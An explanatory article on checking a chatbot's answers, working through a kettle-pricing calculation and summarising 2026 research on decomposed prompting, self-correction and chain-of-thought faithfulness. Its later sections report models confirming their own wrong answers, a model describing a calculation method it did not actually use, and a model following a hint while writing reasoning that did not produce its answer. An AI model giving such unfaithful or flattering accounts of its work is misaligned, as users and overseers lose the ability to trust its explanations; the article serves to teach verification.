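The easiest check is to estimate the size of the answer. The kettles cost roughly €4,500, and duty and freight add about €300 each, for a total of €5,100. Dividing by 225 gives a little under €23 per kettle. With a 25% margin, the cost is three quarters of the price, so the price should be about €30. This estimate is enough to catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a wrong price of €28.13, which looks reasonable because it is only 6% below the correct one.

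The next check is to substitute the answer back into the question. If the shop sells 225 kettles at €30.00, it takes in €6,750.00. Subtracting the cost of €5,062.80 leaves a profit of €1,687.20, which is 24.996% of the revenue. The profit is 30 cents short of a 25% margin. If the shop needs at least 25%, the price has to be €30.01, which gives 25.02%. The program's unrounded result, 30.0018, was correct, but rounding it to the nearest cent put the margin below 25%.

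The table applies both checks to four mistakes.

| Mistake | Price | Against an estimate of €30 | Margin after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty entered as 7 instead of 0.07 | €212.34 | Far too high | 89.4% |
| Mark-up used instead of margin | €28.13 | Plausible | 20.0% |
| Broken kettles left out | €28.13 | Plausible | 20.0% |
| Price rounded to the nearest cent | €30.00 | Plausible | 24.996% |

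The substitution has to use the figures in the original question, not those in the chatbot's working. A chatbot that left out the broken kettles would check €28.13 against 240 sales and find a margin of 25.01%, which seems to confirm the price. Substitution also can't show whether the chatbot has interpreted the question correctly. If duty applies to the freight as well as the goods, the true margin at €30.01 is 24.7%, but a check that applies duty only to the goods will still give 25.02%.

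When a question has more than one answer, substitution doesn't show whether any are missing. Every solution ChatGPT gave to the digit puzzle could have passed the check without the list being complete. Other questions, such as the total of a list, have no condition to test an answer against.

In those cases, a user can solve the problem a second way. For the account with 300 transactions, the final balance should equal the opening balance plus all the deposits minus all the withdrawals, so the user can check the whole chain with two totals from a spreadsheet. For the kettles, the user can start with the cost of one kettle, which is €18.50 plus €1.295 in duty and €1.30 in freight, or €21.095. The shop can sell 93.75% of them, and €21.095 / 0.9375 comes to €22.50, the same cost per sellable kettle as before. A second method is most useful when it shares few steps with the first, because a mistake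 is then less likely to affect both.

The last check is to ask the whole question again in a new chat, leaving out the earlier answer. This takes the longest because the user has to wait for another full solution and, if the answers differ, work out which is right. Matching answers are some evidence that the answer is correct, but not proof, since a model can repeat the same error on a hard step. Asking again is most useful when the other checks are unavailable, as they often are for questions of fact.

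### Comparing a direct answer with a divided one

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested asking a question again by breaking it into subquestions. They gave nine models 1,433 questions that each combine several facts, and didn't let the models search for information. For example, "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" divides into three subquestions: which countries founded the union, what their capitals are, and which capital lies furthest north.

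Each model answered the question directly, then with all the subquestions in one prompt, and then with each subquestion in a separate prompt. The researchers checked by hand how every question was split into subquestions, so a bad split could not explain a wrong answer.

Dividing the questions helped the smaller models, in some cases a great deal. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on one set rose from 31.7% to 58.5% when one prompt contained all the subquestions. GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models gained little, with changes between −8.1 and +5.0 percentage points, probably because these stronger models could already link the facts they had learned, and dividing a question cannot supply a fact that a model never learned.

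Dividing the questions still helped to flag answers that might be wrong. When a model has learned a fact, it tends to give the same answer however the question is asked, while its guesses vary. Madhwal and colleagues therefore rejected a direct answer if it differed from the one reached by dividing the question. They compared this with asking the model "Are you sure?" and rejecting the answer if the reply was no.

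The table shows GPT-5.1's results on the six sets of questions. Each score is the average of the percentage of wrong answers that the check rejected and the percentage of right answers that it accepted. Guessing would score 50%.

| Question set | "Are you sure?" | Direct and divided answers differ | Reject if either check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 66% | 81% | 79% |
| CRAG | 74% | 67% | 81% |
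| FRAMES | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Mintaka | 66% | 65% | 70% |
| MuSiQue | 61% | 72% | 73% |

Disagreement was usually the better signal, and using both checks worked even better on five of the six sets. CRAG was the main exception because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways.

Madhwal and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up to 50 times as many correct answers when the two methods agreed as when they disagreed. That ratio exaggerates the value of the check because the methods agreed on most questions. If they agreed on 90% of questions and agreement had nothing to do with accuracy, the ratio would still be nine.

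Disagreement does not show which answer is right. In the cases the researchers examined from the strongest models, both answers were wrong 67% of the time. A user who gets two different answers to a question of fact should look it up instead of choosing the more convincing one. The comparison also used about 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, while asking "Are you sure?" used about 1.3 times as many.

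### Asking the chatbot to check itself

Asking a model "Are you sure?" is an unreliable check, mainly because models often confirm their wrong answers. On the Bamboogle question set, Llama 3.3 70B rejected only 37% of its wrong answers when asked. Comparing its direct answer with the one it reached by breaking the question into parts caught 90% of them.

Research on longer reasoning has found the same weakness. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models often failed to repair their own reasoning without informative signals from outside. Asking a model to check its answer may also lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) notes that self-correction has lowered scores on some of the harder tests.

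The difficulty is largely in finding the mistake. *SAFE* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models without guidance often could not locate their own logical errors. According to the study's title, models can correct an error once they know where it is. A user who has found the first wrong balance in a list can therefore help by pointing to that line instead of asking for a general review.

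Better models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper's hypothesis, based on a few models, is that strong models avoid the easy mistakes, so the ones they do make are harder to fix. Training can help, as small models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) became much more accurate at judging their own solutions after practising it.

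Feedback from outside the model changes the result because it adds information. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated problems into a logic language for a separate program to solve, and an automatic loop had them correct faulty translations. The researchers attribute the system's performance mainly to this loop. In the SAFE system, a separate checker compares every reasoning step with the supplied evidence and explains any errors.

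Users can provide the same kind of information themselves, such as an error message from a program or a figure from an invoice. The message "At €28.13, selling 225 kettles gives a margin of 20%, but I need 25%" gives the chatbot a fact that its answer has to fit, whereas "Are you sure about €28.13?" adds no new information. It is better to put this information in a new chat with the original question, without the failed attempt.

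### Why readable steps are weak evidence

The steps a chatbot writes out can be clear and correct without being the ones that produced its answer, so reading them is not a reliable check. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described the school method of adding 36 and 59 after using a different one.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a chain of thought affected the outcome. They cut off a model's reasoning after a step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V is that proportion, the effect of a step is

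V after the step − V before the step.

A step counted as consequential if it changed V by more than 0.1. When Qwen3-1.7B worked on mathematics problems with thinking turned off, only about 2% of the steps in its chains were consequential.

It was hard to tell from the wording which steps these were. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

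Du and colleagues then asked other models to pick out the consequential steps from the text, and trained some of them for the task. The trained models did fairly well when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential. When the final answer was right, the figure was only 8% to 16%, which suggests that it is hard to tell from the text of a correct solution which steps mattered.

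A hint in the question can make the reasoning matter even less. In another test, this time with thinking turned on, Qwen3-1.7B judged whether people had behaved badly in 100 everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a hint that the person was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. In most cases, the hint had determined the answer before the model wrote out its reasoning. This is a good reason to leave a suspected answer out of the prompt when asking a chatbot to check a calculation.

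A step can be necessary even if it hardly changes V. If a model would almost always calculate 240 × €18.50 next, writing down €4,440 barely affects V, even though the rest of the solution depends on it. Du and colleagues found that, with thinking turned on, Qwen3-1.7B was already likely to reach the right answer at the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% without thinking. They interpret this as the model having effectively solved the problems before the response begins. But each of the 50 continuations included all the reasoning still to come, so a high V at the start may only mean that the model usually reasons its way to the right answer. He and colleagues' experiments support that reading, since erasing the chain of thought sharply lowered accuracy. Du and colleagues also used small models, mostly without thinking, so the proportions may differ in commercial chatbots.

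A reader can still check whether each written step is true. The line 240 × €18.50 = €4,440 is correct no matter how the model arrived at its price, and a false line is worth investigating even if the final answer looks right.
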